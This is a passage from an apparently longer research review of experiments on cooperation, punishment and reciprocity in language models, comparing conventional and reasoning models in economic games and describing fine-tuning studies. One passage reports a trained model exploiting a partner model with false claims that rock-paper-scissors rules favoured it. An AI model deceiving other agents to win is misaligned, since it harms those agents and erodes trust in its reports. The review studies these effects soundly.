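Li and Shirado then compared conventional and reasoning models from five developers in three games about giving, running 100 trials of each model in each game. In the dictator game, the model has 100 points and decides how many to give to a partner who has none. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player either keeps 100 points or gives them to the partner, who receives 200. The third game was the same one-round public goods game.

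The table gives the average number of points given in the dictator game and the percentage of trials with cooperation in the other two games. Each arrow points from the conventional version's result to the reasoning version's result.

| Pair | Dictator game | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 49.6 → 42.0 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47.3 → 29.7 | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
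| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 48.8 → 27.6 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 41.0 → 32.1 | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | 50.0 → 9.9 | 100 → 0 | 64 → 0 |

The reasoning model cooperated less than the conventional model in all 15 comparisons, and 14 of the differences are statistically significant. The exception is DeepSeek in the prisoner's dilemma, where even the conventional model hardly cooperated. Averaged over the five pairs, cooperation was 79% for conventional models and 23% for reasoning models in the prisoner's dilemma, and 76% and 23% in the public goods game. This pattern is hard to attribute to one developer's training recipe.

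The size of the effect depends on the developer, though. Turning on thinking mode eliminated Qwen's cooperation in both two-choice games but lowered Claude's by only four and six points. Claude with thinking on was also far more cooperative than DeepSeek-V3, a conventional model. Whether a model reasons is therefore a poor predictor of its cooperation rate unless the developer is also known.

None of these games contains a past, so they measure only the opening move, not reciprocity.

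Whether defection is the right choice in such a game depends on what the model assumes about future interaction. Li and Shirado deliberately left this open by stating in their prompts that preferable strategies, trust and future interaction are all uncertain. If the game did continue with the same players, grim trigger could sustain cooperation at a continuation probability of one third in the public goods game and one half in the prisoner's dilemma, but the prompts give no continuation probability. A reasoning model may therefore keep its points because it gives less weight to the other players' payoffs, or because it interprets the incomplete description as a single-round game, and we cannot tell which from the results alone.

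### Paying to punish

The other three games test whether a model will give up points to punish another player. In the ultimatum game, a partner offers part of 100 points and the model names the lowest offer it would accept, knowing that a rejection leaves both with nothing. In second-party punishment, the model has given 50 points to a partner who gave nothing back, and it can give up 6 points to take 30 from that partner. In third-party punishment, the model watches one player take points from another and can give up 6 points to punish the taker.

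The table gives the lowest acceptable offer in points, then the percentage of trials in which the model punished.

| Pair | Ultimatum | Second-party | Third-party |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 10.0 → 6.8 | 13 → 4 | 98 → 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 9.2 → 7.6 | 100 → 74 | 100 → 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 10.0 → 21.9 | 90 → 79 | 95 → 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 20.1 → 22.1 | 92 → 74 | 97 → 100 |
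| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | 27.5 → 21.2 | 96 → 57 | 100 → 59 |

The OpenAI, Google and Qwen reasoning versions punished less in all three games, although the OpenAI and Google drops in the ultimatum game are small enough to be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with thinking on punished less in the second-party game but more in the other two. The rises in third-party punishment are small, because DeepSeek-V3 and Claude without thinking were already close to 100%. R1's rise in the ultimatum game is larger, with R1 demanding more than twice as much as V3.

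Li and Shirado treat all three games as measures of norm enforcement, but a model in the second-party game has just had its generosity exploited, while one in the third-party game has lost nothing itself. GPT-4o behaved very differently in these two games, punishing 98% of the time on behalf of a stranger and 13% of the time on its own behalf. Only second-party punishment fell in all five pairs, so the consistent finding is that reasoning models retaliate less for their own losses. The evidence on enforcing norms for others is mixed.

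Even if retaliation of this kind is weaker, that does not imply a smaller reciprocity gap. Tit-for-tat retaliates by withholding its next contribution, which saves points, so a player could follow it perfectly without ever spending points to punish. To calculate a gap, Li and Shirado would also have needed to give the model another chance to contribute, both after its partner had given and after its partner had not.

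The order of the options may have affected these results too. In every two-choice game, Option A was the cooperative or punishing choice. A conventional model that preferred the first option would therefore appear both cooperative and willing to punish. If reasoning weakened that preference, cooperation and punishment would both fall. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose Option A in at least 96% of trials in all four two-choice games. Li and Shirado leave randomising the order to future work.

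Option order cannot explain all of the drops. GPT-4o rarely chose Option A in the second-party game, and DeepSeek-V3 rarely chose it in the prisoner's dilemma. In the dictator game, which has no options to choose between, giving still fell in every pair. Option order therefore casts more doubt on the size of the drops than on their direction.

### Ten rounds with GPT-4o and o1

To test repeated play, Li and Shirado formed groups of four from GPT-4o and o1 in every possible mix. Each mix played a ten-round public goods game 100 times. After each round, the models learned what the others had chosen and what they had earned. The researchers did not tell the models that the game would repeat or how many rounds it would last.

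Groups made up entirely of GPT-4o cooperated almost all the time, and groups made up entirely of o1 cooperated about 20% of the time. The reported earnings were 3,932 points per GPT-4o group and 740 per o1 group. These figures must exclude the points players received each round, because four players who never contributed would still collect 4,000 points in endowments. Each contribution makes the group 100 points richer, so GPT-4o players contributed in 98% of their 40 decisions and o1 players in 18.5%. GPT-4o groups gained about five times as much from cooperation, but with endowments included, their total income was only about 1.7 times as large, at roughly 7,900 points compared with 4,700.

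The best evidence that low cooperation harmed o1 comes from the all-o1 groups, where every member finished the ten rounds with fewer points than it would have had if the group had cooperated. In mixed groups, the o1 players earned more than their GPT-4o partners, at least in the early rounds, by keeping their own points while still receiving a share of the pool. That advantage shrank as GPT-4o cut its contributions.

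The mixed groups also provide the study's only hint about reciprocity. GPT-4o's cooperation fell when it played with o1, and fell faster in groups with more o1 players. Meanwhile, o1 contributed somewhat more when it played with GPT-4o, which a player who always defects would not do. Li and Shirado compare this to people joining a bandwagon, but in a public goods game, copying the majority and reciprocating the group's treatment produce the same moves.

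Much of what happened over ten rounds is compatible with two models that both respond to their partners but start with very different cooperation rates, plus a slight tendency for cooperation to decline. Suppose every player contributed with a probability equal to the share of the other three who had contributed in the last round. A group's average cooperation rate would then stay where it started. An all-o1 group that opened at 20% would remain around 20%, as the real ones did. A group with two of each model would stay at its opening rate of 57.5%, whereas the real groups fell below 50%.

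That is only a possible reading, because Li and Shirado do not report how often each model contributed after its partners had contributed, or how often it did so after they had not. Someone could calculate these rates from their published data.

### A choice of institutions

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their models a longer game with a way to discipline free-riders. It follows an experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006), in which people could choose whether to belong to a group with punishments and rewards. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds, and each round had three stages:

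1. Each player joined either an institution with sanctions or one without.
2. Each player received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to its institution's pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided among the institution's members.
3. Members of the sanctioning institution could spend up to 20 further tokens on the others. A token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and a token spent on punishment took three away.

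Each player earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything and nobody used sanctions, and 40 if nobody contributed. In the table, free-riding means contributing five tokens or fewer. The last column gives the behaviour type the researchers assigned to each model.

| Model | Average contribution | Chose sanctions (%) | Free-riding (%) | Tokens earned per round | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
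| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6 | 0 | 46.8 | Increasingly cooperative |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9 | 0 | 41.4 | Increasingly cooperative |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5 | 0 | 45.7 | Increasingly cooperative |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5 | 0 | 48.1 | Increasingly cooperative |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5 | 29.5 | 37.0 | Unstable |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100 | 0 | 41.5 | No change |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9 | 7.2 | 43.7 | No change |
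| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6 | 51.4 | 43.5 | Unstable |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0 | 69.3 | 39.8 | Increasingly defecting |

The four conventional models rank highest, and none of them contributed five tokens or fewer. People in the original experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average, about the same as Llama. All four conventional models showed the first type of behaviour, in which contributions stayed high or grew. The five reasoning models (counting o3-mini's three effort settings separately) split among the remaining types. Only o1-mini's contributions fell steadily towards zero. Those of o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort fluctuated, while those of o3-mini at low and medium effort settled near 10 tokens.

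The paper's subtitle describes reasoning models as becoming free-riders, which fits o1-mini well but o3-mini poorly. At medium effort, o3-mini never free-rode and always joined the institution that could punish it.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe the unchanging contributions as rigid rule-following. That may be right, but seven strict reciprocators who all started at 10 tokens would also never change their contributions.

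o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased, from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6 at high effort. Li and Shirado found the opposite when they lengthened GPT-4o's reasoning. The high-effort figure comes from a single run of seven copies, and o1-preview also had only one run because of the cost, so the trend may not hold up. Still, it is evidence against a simple rule that more reasoning reduces cooperation.

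### Punishment that made groups poorer

Groups that contributed more did not always earn more. Contributions of 12.6 tokens should have given each o3-mini player at high effort about 47.5 tokens a round, but each earned 37.0, less than if nobody had contributed or punished. Punishments account for the difference. Each one takes one token from the punisher and three from the target, so the group loses four, whereas a reward only moves a token from one player to another. GPT-4o mini also lost heavily to punishments. It contributed more than any reasoning model but earned less than o1-preview and o3-mini at low effort.

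People in the original experiment gave 1.66 punishments for every reward. All the language models rewarded more often than they punished, but the reasoning models relied more on punishment. Their ratios of punishments to rewards ranged from 0.08 to 0.88, with four of the five above 0.2. Three of the four conventional models had ratios of 0.06 or less, and GPT-4o mini had 0.50. The claim that reasoning makes models less willing to punish had mixed support in the one-shot games and does not extend to this game. A ratio can rise because a model punishes more or because it rewards less, but o3-mini's lost tokens show that it, at least, punished a great deal.

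### The reasons models gave

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked every model to justify each decision. When Llama contributed all 20 tokens, its stated aim was to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff", and it added that a large contribution might influence how others rewarded it. In the institution without sanctions, o1-mini wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". It also cited the lack of any mechanism to enforce cooperation, although it had chosen to join that institution.

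Both models appealed to their own payoff. The researchers used GPT-4o to sort thousands of such justifications into categories and found the same pattern. Economic reasoning appeared in 86% of the contribution decisions of the increasingly cooperative models and in 92% of o1-mini's, a difference within the margin of error. But the cooperative models justified 91.5% of their contributions partly as a way to foster cooperation, compared with 28.1% for o1-mini. Open free-riding appeared in 0.1% of the cooperative models' decisions and 28.3% of o1-mini's.

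So self-interested calculation alone does not distinguish the free-rider from the cooperators. Llama's reasoning included the effect of its contribution on other players' later behaviour, while o1-mini's reasoning, in the quoted passage, assumed that others would keep contributing about 10 tokens whatever it did. Keeping everything would be the best reply if that assumption were true, but it is a mistake if the others reciprocate.

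These justifications may not give the real reasons for the decisions. The models write them in the format the prompt requests, and the o-series models write them after a longer chain of reasoning that the experimenters could not see.

The conventional models also wrote a justification before every contribution, so the study did not test any models without reasoning. GPT-4o's contributions fell by more than half when Li and Shirado made it list reasoning steps before a single decision. In this study, it wrote out reasons in all 15 rounds with sanctions available and never free-rode. A repeated game with sanctions seems to offset much of the effect of written reasoning on GPT-4o.

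### Whether the end of the game was known

Neither repeated experiment had an announced last round, so backward induction does not explain the free-riding. The prompts that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues print include the current round number but not the total. Leaving sanctions aside, grim trigger could sustain full contributions in a group of seven, all in one institution, if the probability of another round were above about 56%. The prompts do not give this probability, so free-riding is not clearly a miscalculation.

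In the institutions game, the experimenters also shuffled the players' identifiers after every round, so a model could respond to the group's record but could not repay or punish a particular player over time. Because direct reciprocity depends on recognising a partner, the game is a weaker test of it than an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma.

One-shot generosity poorly predicted how much DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o contributed in repeated games. DeepSeek-V3 contributed in 23% of Li and Shirado's one-round public goods games and GPT-4o in 96%. In the repeated institutions game, DeepSeek-V3 contributed 72% of its tokens on average and GPT-4o 69%. The games differed in more than length, since only the repeated one had sanctions. But researchers using only one-shot games would have found a large difference in generosity between the two models.

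### What else differs between two products

Li and Shirado assume that models from the same family share similar training data and architecture, because their developers released them close together. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1 in December. It could have changed any other stage of training between the two releases, and it does not publish the checkpoints that outsiders would need to find out. If the preference training for o1 put less weight on sounding generous, o1 would cooperate less than GPT-4o even if reasoning had no effect.

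The Claude and Qwen pairs avoid most of this problem because the difference within each pair is a setting that changes how long the model reasons before it answers. But the setting doesn't change the model's training, so the 15 comparisons together mix the effect of reasoning training with the effect of reasoning before answering.

The institutions study has a less balanced sample. Its five reasoning models all come from OpenAI, and four are "mini" models, while the conventional models come from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta. The study therefore can't distinguish an effect of reasoning from behavior specific to OpenAI's small reasoning models. The researchers also sampled the conventional models at a temperature of 1.0, while the reasoning models used their own internal settings.

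The researchers retested two models, Llama and o1-mini, and the contrast between them persisted when the rules or the wording changed. When the multiplier was raised from 1.6 to 2.5, Llama contributed 94% of its tokens and o1-mini 7%. When a new prompt described the game as a community project, o1-mini's free-riding dropped from 69% to 46%, compared with zero for Llama. The researchers ran each variation only once. These checks make it less likely that the contrast depends on one particular prompt, but they cannot show that reasoning training caused it.

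### The human parallel

Li and Shirado took their title from Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012), who found that people forced to decide quickly in a public goods game were more likely to cooperate than people who decided slowly. In the 2012 paper's account, generosity is intuitive and deliberation suppresses it. The models seem to fit this account, since o1 took an average of 26 seconds to answer and GPT-4o took 2.

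The finding that time pressure makes people more cooperative is less secure than the parallel suggests. Li and Shirado themselves describe the results of later experiments as mixed. Capraro and Cococcioni (2016) reported that extreme time pressure favoured self-regarding choices, while a meta-analysis by Rand in the same year supported the original finding. Comparing GPT-4o with o1 is also unlike hurrying a person, because the two are different models, so the prompting experiment is the closer match.

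Li and Shirado offer an explanation that does not depend on the human evidence. They suggest that training on human preferences teaches a model to be considerate, so it gives when it answers at once. Reasoning techniques, they suggest, come partly from work on poker and other games where one player's gain is another's loss, and may lead models to treat other games the same way. The claim about preference training is plausible, but the claim about reasoning training is doubtful, since the mathematics problems used in that training have no opponent. GPT-4o's five steps suggest a simpler possibility, that reasoning makes a model more likely to treat a game as a problem with a correct answer, and to assume that the correct answer is the one that earns the most points.

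### Newer models with a goal and a future

All of these models are now old. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran their simulations between January and March 2025. The *CoopEval* benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues covers a later generation. In its main games, unlike in Li and Shirado's, the prompt instructs each model to maximise its own points.

In single-round games, nearly all of these models defected, whether or not they were reasoning models. The one clear exception was GPT-4o, the oldest model in the set, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models, including conventional ones, on written reasoning from earlier models. If so, today's conventional models are trained differently from the ones Li and Shirado paired with reasoning models.

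In the repeated version, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and the models saw the last three rounds. The 80% chance is well above the threshold of one half for both the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game at these payoffs. Every model played against every other. The table gives average payoffs over four games, scaled so that 0 is what a player earns if everybody defects and 1 is what it earns if everybody cooperates.

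| Model | Reasons before answering | One round | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning off | No | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning on | Yes | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-30B | Only when prompted | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | Only when prompted | −0.13 | 0.50 |

Repetition raised the average payoff from 0.07 to 0.59. The three reasoning models earned between 0.59 and 0.63, and the others between 0.50 and 0.65. Gemini 3 Flash's payoffs with and without reasoning differed by only 0.02, well within the uncertainty of more than 0.1 on each. The population average could not rise that far unless many players cooperated, although an individual model could in principle score well by exploiting its partners.

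Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify the models' written reasoning. The reasons for cooperating that GPT-5.2 identified most often were the player's own utility and equilibrium strategy. When cooperating could bring later benefits, calculation and cooperation went together. GPT-5.2 identified reciprocity as a reason only occasionally, mostly in the reasoning of two reasoning models, Claude and Gemini with reasoning on.

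Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned more. The population's average payoff fell to 0.02 in the one-round games and rose to 0.99 in the repeated games. So in the repeated games, the successful models cooperated with each other, and Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning on was among the best performers against the final population.

This conflicts with Li and Shirado less directly than it seems to. Their prompts gave the model no goal, so they measured its default goal, or at least its interpretation of the task. *CoopEval* supplies the goal and measures how well the model pursues it. Reasoning could make a model more inclined to assume that only its own points matter, which Li and Shirado's design would detect but *CoopEval*'s would hide.

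Cooperation was also fragile in another version, where the models met a new partner each round and could read that partner's record. The average payoff fell to 0.32, or to 0.23 when the record also covered the partner's earlier partners. The models defected 80 to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in its last round, which looks like retaliation on behalf of others. But they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, whereas a reciprocator should do the opposite.

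Other recent results are mixed. Among the models in Affonso's games that can reason before they answer, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated often and GPT-5 Nano hardly ever did. Tewolde and colleagues compared a single Gemini model with its reasoning switched on and off, running each match-up only three times. Their comparison shows that reasoning before an answer need not reduce cooperation in a repeated game, but it cannot isolate the effect of reasoning training, because the model had already had that training in both settings.

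## Fine-tuning experiments that change reciprocity on purpose

Researchers who train models themselves can change one thing and hold the rest constant, which they can't do when comparing finished models. If they train two copies of a model the same way but with different rewards or examples, any difference in later play comes from that change or from chance variation between training runs. These experiments therefore provide the strongest causal evidence about reciprocity. But they show what training can do to a model, and ordinary post-training may have had different effects on the models people use.

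### Four rewards for one small model

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma2-2b-it, a post-trained Google model with about two billion parameters, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They used PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The partner was either tit-for-tat or another language model. They compared four rewards:

- the model's own points;
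- the sum of both players' points, which represents utilitarian ethics;
- a penalty of 3 for defecting against a partner who has just cooperated, which represents duty-based ethics;
- the model's own points with the same penalty subtracted.

The table shows how each reward affects the incentive to retaliate. It lists the extra reward in the current round for cooperating instead of defecting, using the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and assuming that the partner repeats its last move.

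| Reward | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Own points | −2 | −1 |
| Both players' points | +1 | +3 |
| Penalty only | +3 | 0 |
| Own points with penalty | +1 | −1 |

Without the penalty, defecting against a cooperator earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. The penalty cuts the 5 to 2, so cooperating scores 1 point more. The penalty doesn't apply after the opponent defects, when defecting earns 1 point and cooperating earns 0. A model that learned only from the current round would therefore cooperate after cooperation and defect after defection, as tit-for-tat does. A penalty of 1.5 would be too small, because defecting against a cooperator would still earn 3.5 points, more than the 3 for cooperating.

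On its own, the penalty trains a model to return cooperation but not to retaliate. An unconditional cooperator and a tit-for-tat player both avoid it. After the partner defects, cooperating and defecting earn the same reward, so under the RLHF formula a model that retaliated 60% of the time before training would still do so afterward. In practice, learning to cooperate after cooperation could also make the model cooperate more after defection, since the prompts are nearly identical. Rewarding the sum of both players' points discourages retaliation, because cooperating with a defector takes 1 point from the model and gives the partner 4.

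The table leaves out later rounds. Against tit-for-tat, a defection also makes the partner defect in the next round, so even training a model on its own points may favor cooperation. Tit-for-tat defects only after the model does, so once the model always cooperates, it no longer encounters defections and training stops shaping its response to them.

Tennant and colleagues found that a model trained to play selfishly could unlearn that strategy when it was then trained with a moral reward. They could not reliably measure how the model played before any training, because the untuned Gemma rarely gave a permitted answer. Comparing models trained with different rewards is therefore more informative than comparing them with the starting model.

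### Training on the model's own points

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, asked whether a model trained for its own payoff would learn to defect. They took Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of 4 to 8 billion parameters that had already been post-trained, and trained each against copies of itself in three games of ten rounds. The first was the prisoner's dilemma, with the options labelled A and B and the game not named. In the second, two players propose how to split hats, books and balls that they may value differently. In the third, Trust-and-Split, they split coins, but neither knows at first who values them more, so they exchange messages before proposing.

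In every game, all the models ended up at or near the payoffs that players get when both act greedily. In the prisoner's dilemma, they all started above that level. In Trust-and-Split, the trained players honestly revealed their private information but then claimed all the coins.

This may seem odd, since a self-interested player can do well by cooperating in a repeated game. But that depends on how strongly the partner responds. Suppose the partner reacts only to the model's last move, with reciprocity gap g. Defecting once against a cooperating partner gains 2 points immediately. It also makes the partner less likely to cooperate in the next round by g, which costs the model 3g points if it has returned to cooperating. With the discount of 0.9 per round that Piche and colleagues used in this game, defecting pays if

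2 > 0.9 × 3g,

or g < 0.74.

A partner who cooperates 90% of the time after cooperation and 30% after defection has a gap of 0.60 between the two rates. Training against this partner would reward defection, even though the partner reciprocates. In self-play, the partner then learns to defect too, which leaves less reason to cooperate.

The known ending of the fixed-length games probably wasn't the main cause of defection, because Piche and colleagues report no difference when they trained on games of random length.

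### Building reciprocity into the update

To get conditional cooperation, Piche and colleagues kept each player's payoff as the objective but changed how training assigned credit to its moves. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes a move more likely if it has a positive advantage, meaning that it led to a better result than average. Their method, Advantage Alignment, adds a second term. In simplified notation, the credit for a move is

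A + βγ × B × H,

where A is the move's advantage to the model and B its advantage to the partner. H is the sum of the model's own earlier advantages, with recent rounds counting more. The number β sets the strength of the added term, and γ is the discount.

Suppose that cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the model and +3 for its partner. Let the only earlier round have gone well, with an advantage of +2, and use the values from the prisoner's dilemma runs, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. Then H = 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the credit for cooperating is

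−1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × 1.8 = +1.43.

If the earlier round had gone badly, with an advantage of −2, the credit would be −3.43, and training would suppress the same generous move instead of reinforcing it. The model therefore learns to help its partner when earlier rounds have gone well and to stop helping when they have gone badly.

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct this way eight times in each game, with different random seeds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained models cooperated with copies of themselves and with a program that always cooperates. Against a program that always defects, they lost the first round and then defected. The table gives average points per round in the other two games, with the first player's points first.

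| Pairing | Item split | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy player with greedy player | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment with cooperator | 134.0 to 102.7 | 44.9 to 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy player | 82.0 to 86.5 | 26.2 to 30.0 |
| Cooperator with greedy player | 68.3 to 141.7 | 17.5 to 50.6 |

The cooperators in Trust-and-Split are models trained on the sum of both players' points. They scored an almost perfect 49.9 points each when paired together, but greedy players exploited them badly, as the earlier calculation for that reward suggested. The models trained with Advantage Alignment lost only a little to greedy players. They also took advantage of partners who never punished them, so they were less generous than tit-for-tat.

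The best causal test removed the added term but kept the starting model, the game and the rest of the algorithm the same. Average payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 2.96, close to full mutual cooperation, to 1.0, which is constant mutual defection. The model became greedy with all three seeds. The added term must therefore account for the cooperation.

The method isn't reliable, though. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight seeds ended up greedy. If those two earned 27.5 points each, the other six must have averaged about 46, so the mean of 41.6 describes neither group well. Piche and colleagues also tried the method on Olmo 3 7B Instruct without adjusting the settings, and all three runs ended up producing malformed output.

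They report payoffs by type of partner instead of the probability of cooperating after each kind of move. Those payoffs can't separate tit-for-tat from grim trigger, because partners who always cooperate or always defect never change their behaviour. One sample game is more informative because the trained model defected after its partner did, then returned to cooperation when the partner did. Data from many such games would show how often it forgives.

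### The partner matters as much as the reward

Piche and colleagues next froze the models they had trained with Advantage Alignment and trained new models against them, rewarding the new models only for their own points. The same reward had produced greedy behavior in self-play, but here the new models learned to cooperate. Whether this reward leads to defection therefore depends on whether defecting against the partner earns more points, as it evidently did against copies of these post-trained models.

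Training against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, had the opposite result. After about 50 training steps in Trust-and-Split, the new model began to exploit GPT-OSS. The value of the coins depended on a rock-paper-scissors hand, and the new model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, which GPT-OSS accepted. A single run against GPT-5 nano ended similarly.

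Training that takes the partner's learning into account doesn't always produce reciprocity either. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), trained language models influenced how their partners learned. They steered partners towards outcomes that maximised the trained models' own payoffs in the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, but towards mutual benefit in a modified version and in the stag hunt, a game in which both players do best by acting together.

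The more recent *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) studies players that don't use language. It pretrains randomly initialised sequence models on 200,000 games between random strategies. Each player then chooses its moves by using its model to simulate the next 15 rounds. The players learn from neither human text nor assistant training, so any conditional cooperation they learn must come from something else. This makes them a useful comparison for language models, but they provide no evidence about what a particular post-training stage does.

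### Two utility functions and 400 examples each

Supervised fine-tuning can also change reciprocity, without any reward during play. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two copies of GPT-4o on 400 worked solutions each. The solutions for one copy maximised the player's own expected payoff. Those for the other gave equal weight to that payoff and to what the player would earn if its partner followed the same rule, an idea the researchers take from Kant's ethics.

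The training game was a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. The second player's choice directly measures conditional cooperation, though in a single round. The table compares the models with people in an experiment by Van Leeuwen and Alger (2024), using the same kinds of payoffs.

| Player | Cooperates first | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Reciprocity gap |
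|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning | 97% | 98% | 2% | 0.96 |
| Self-interested version | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Moral version | 98% | 89% | 6% | 0.83 |

Self-interested training eliminated reciprocity but slightly raised the rate of cooperation on the first move, so an evaluation of first moves alone would have missed the loss of reciprocity.

This was an easy rule to learn. A second player who cares only about points always defects in this game, so all 400 examples had the same answer for both of the second player's decisions. The first player's decision was harder and the model learned it poorly. With payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, it estimated that half of its partners would return cooperation and 47% would cooperate even after a defection. On those estimates, cooperating earns

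0.50 × 45 + 0.50 × 10 = 27.5 points,

while defecting earns

0.47 × 90 + 0.53 × 15 = 50.3 points.

The model cooperated every time. Lu and colleagues suggest this was because they had selected many examples in which cooperating first was the best choice.

The moral utility function doesn't always favour reciprocity. Against a partner with the same rule, a player that cooperates when moving first earns 2R across the two roles if it also returns cooperation when moving second, and T + S if it exploits cooperation. With T = 90, R = 65 and S = 10, returning cooperation earns 30 more points. Against the partners assumed in training, 33% of whom cooperate first, it earns 0.33 × 25 = 8.25 fewer expected points than exploiting. When R is 45, returning cooperation earns less in both comparisons, because two players then earn more in total when one exploits the other.

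Fine-tuning changed the model's play. In five of the six payoff settings, it always cooperated after the other player cooperated and never after the other player defected. In the setting with R = 45, it cooperated 32% of the time after cooperation and 38% after defection, so its reciprocity gap was slightly negative.

GPT-4o's behaviour before fine-tuning is also relevant to the idea that post-training suppresses retaliation. It defected after 98% of its partner's defections and had a much larger reciprocity gap than people did. But this depended on the prompt, since the model kept cooperating even after defections when Lu and colleagues gave it the exact instructions written for human participants. Telling the original GPT-4o to be rational or moral worked less well than fine-tuning. Both instructions led to high cooperation, but without the systematic responses to the partner that the two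 theories imply.

OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, although they had not had this fine-tuning. Very different training can therefore produce the same moves, so self-interested play is weak evidence of how a model was trained.

### Transfer to other games

So far, fine-tuning has changed reciprocity most clearly in the games used for training. Lu and colleagues trained their models on the prisoner's dilemma and also tested them in a two-player trust game. The trustee always earns more by keeping the whole investment, so the self-interested version should never have returned anything. It returned something 55% of the time, compared with 95% for the original GPT-4o and 88% for the moral version. Training had therefore weakened reciprocity in the trust game but not removed it.

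In the most unequal setting of the ultimatum game, the responder earned 15 points for accepting an offer and 10 for refusing it. The model trained for self-interest refused every time, even though accepting would have earned it more, while the original model had accepted 54% of the time. One possible reason is that the training examples had strengthened a habit of choosing the uncooperative option, which in this game was refusal.

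In a repeated pricing game between two firms, cooperation between sellers means higher prices for customers. When the prompt implicitly encouraged collusion, the original GPT-4o set the highest prices, followed by the self-interested version. The moral version, which had usually returned cooperation in the training game, was the least collusive and set the lowest prices. These average prices don't show how each model responded to a rival's price cut, which would be the closest equivalent of retaliation.

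Tennant and colleagues tested their models in four other matrix games and found that some of the moral strategies carried over. *MoralReason* (2025) criticises this evidence because the training and test games are so similar. The order of the answer tokens also affected some results, so some of the apparent transfer may be a learned preference for a token. A stronger test would use a game with a different structure, unfamiliar labels and a scripted defection.

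### Starting points and labels

All the language models trained in these experiments had already been post-trained, so the experiments can't show whether the same reward would affect a base model in the same way, or whether earlier SFT made reciprocity easier to teach. Except for GPT-4o, whose earlier checkpoints are not public, the models trained by Tennant and colleagues and by Piche and colleagues were also small.

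The labels on a game's options can distort measurements before and after training. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models with several versions of the same game. The larger models cooperated at or near 100% whenever the options were called Cooperate and Defect, even when the payoffs changed. When the options were called Circle and Square, all four mixed their moves erratically. If a fine-tuned model cooperates less under the original labels, training may have changed its response to the word "cooperate" more than its treatment of partners. Piche and colleagues used neutral labels, which reduce this problem, but found that behaviour could still depend on the required answer format.

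### Training data behind released models

None of these experiments traces a released model's reciprocity to particular SFT examples or preference judgements. The researchers supplied their own rewards and solutions, which differ greatly from the data used to train a general assistant. In the checkpoint comparison, most of the increase in the memory curse appeared at SFT, but Liu and colleagues did not identify which examples were responsible.

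Fine-tuning on ordinary assistant data could plausibly change how a model plays games, because training on one kind of task can affect behavior on another. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 400 game solutions and found that it became much better at resisting attempts to bypass its safety rules, though the examples had nothing to do with safety.

To test this, a researcher could train two copies of one base model, leaving replies that forgive rude users out of one copy's SFT data, and then have both play against scripted partners. The same design would work for preference training if the researcher removed or reversed the judgements about forgiving replies. These experiments need not take much compute for small models, since each of Piche and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma runs took about six hours on a single H100 processor.
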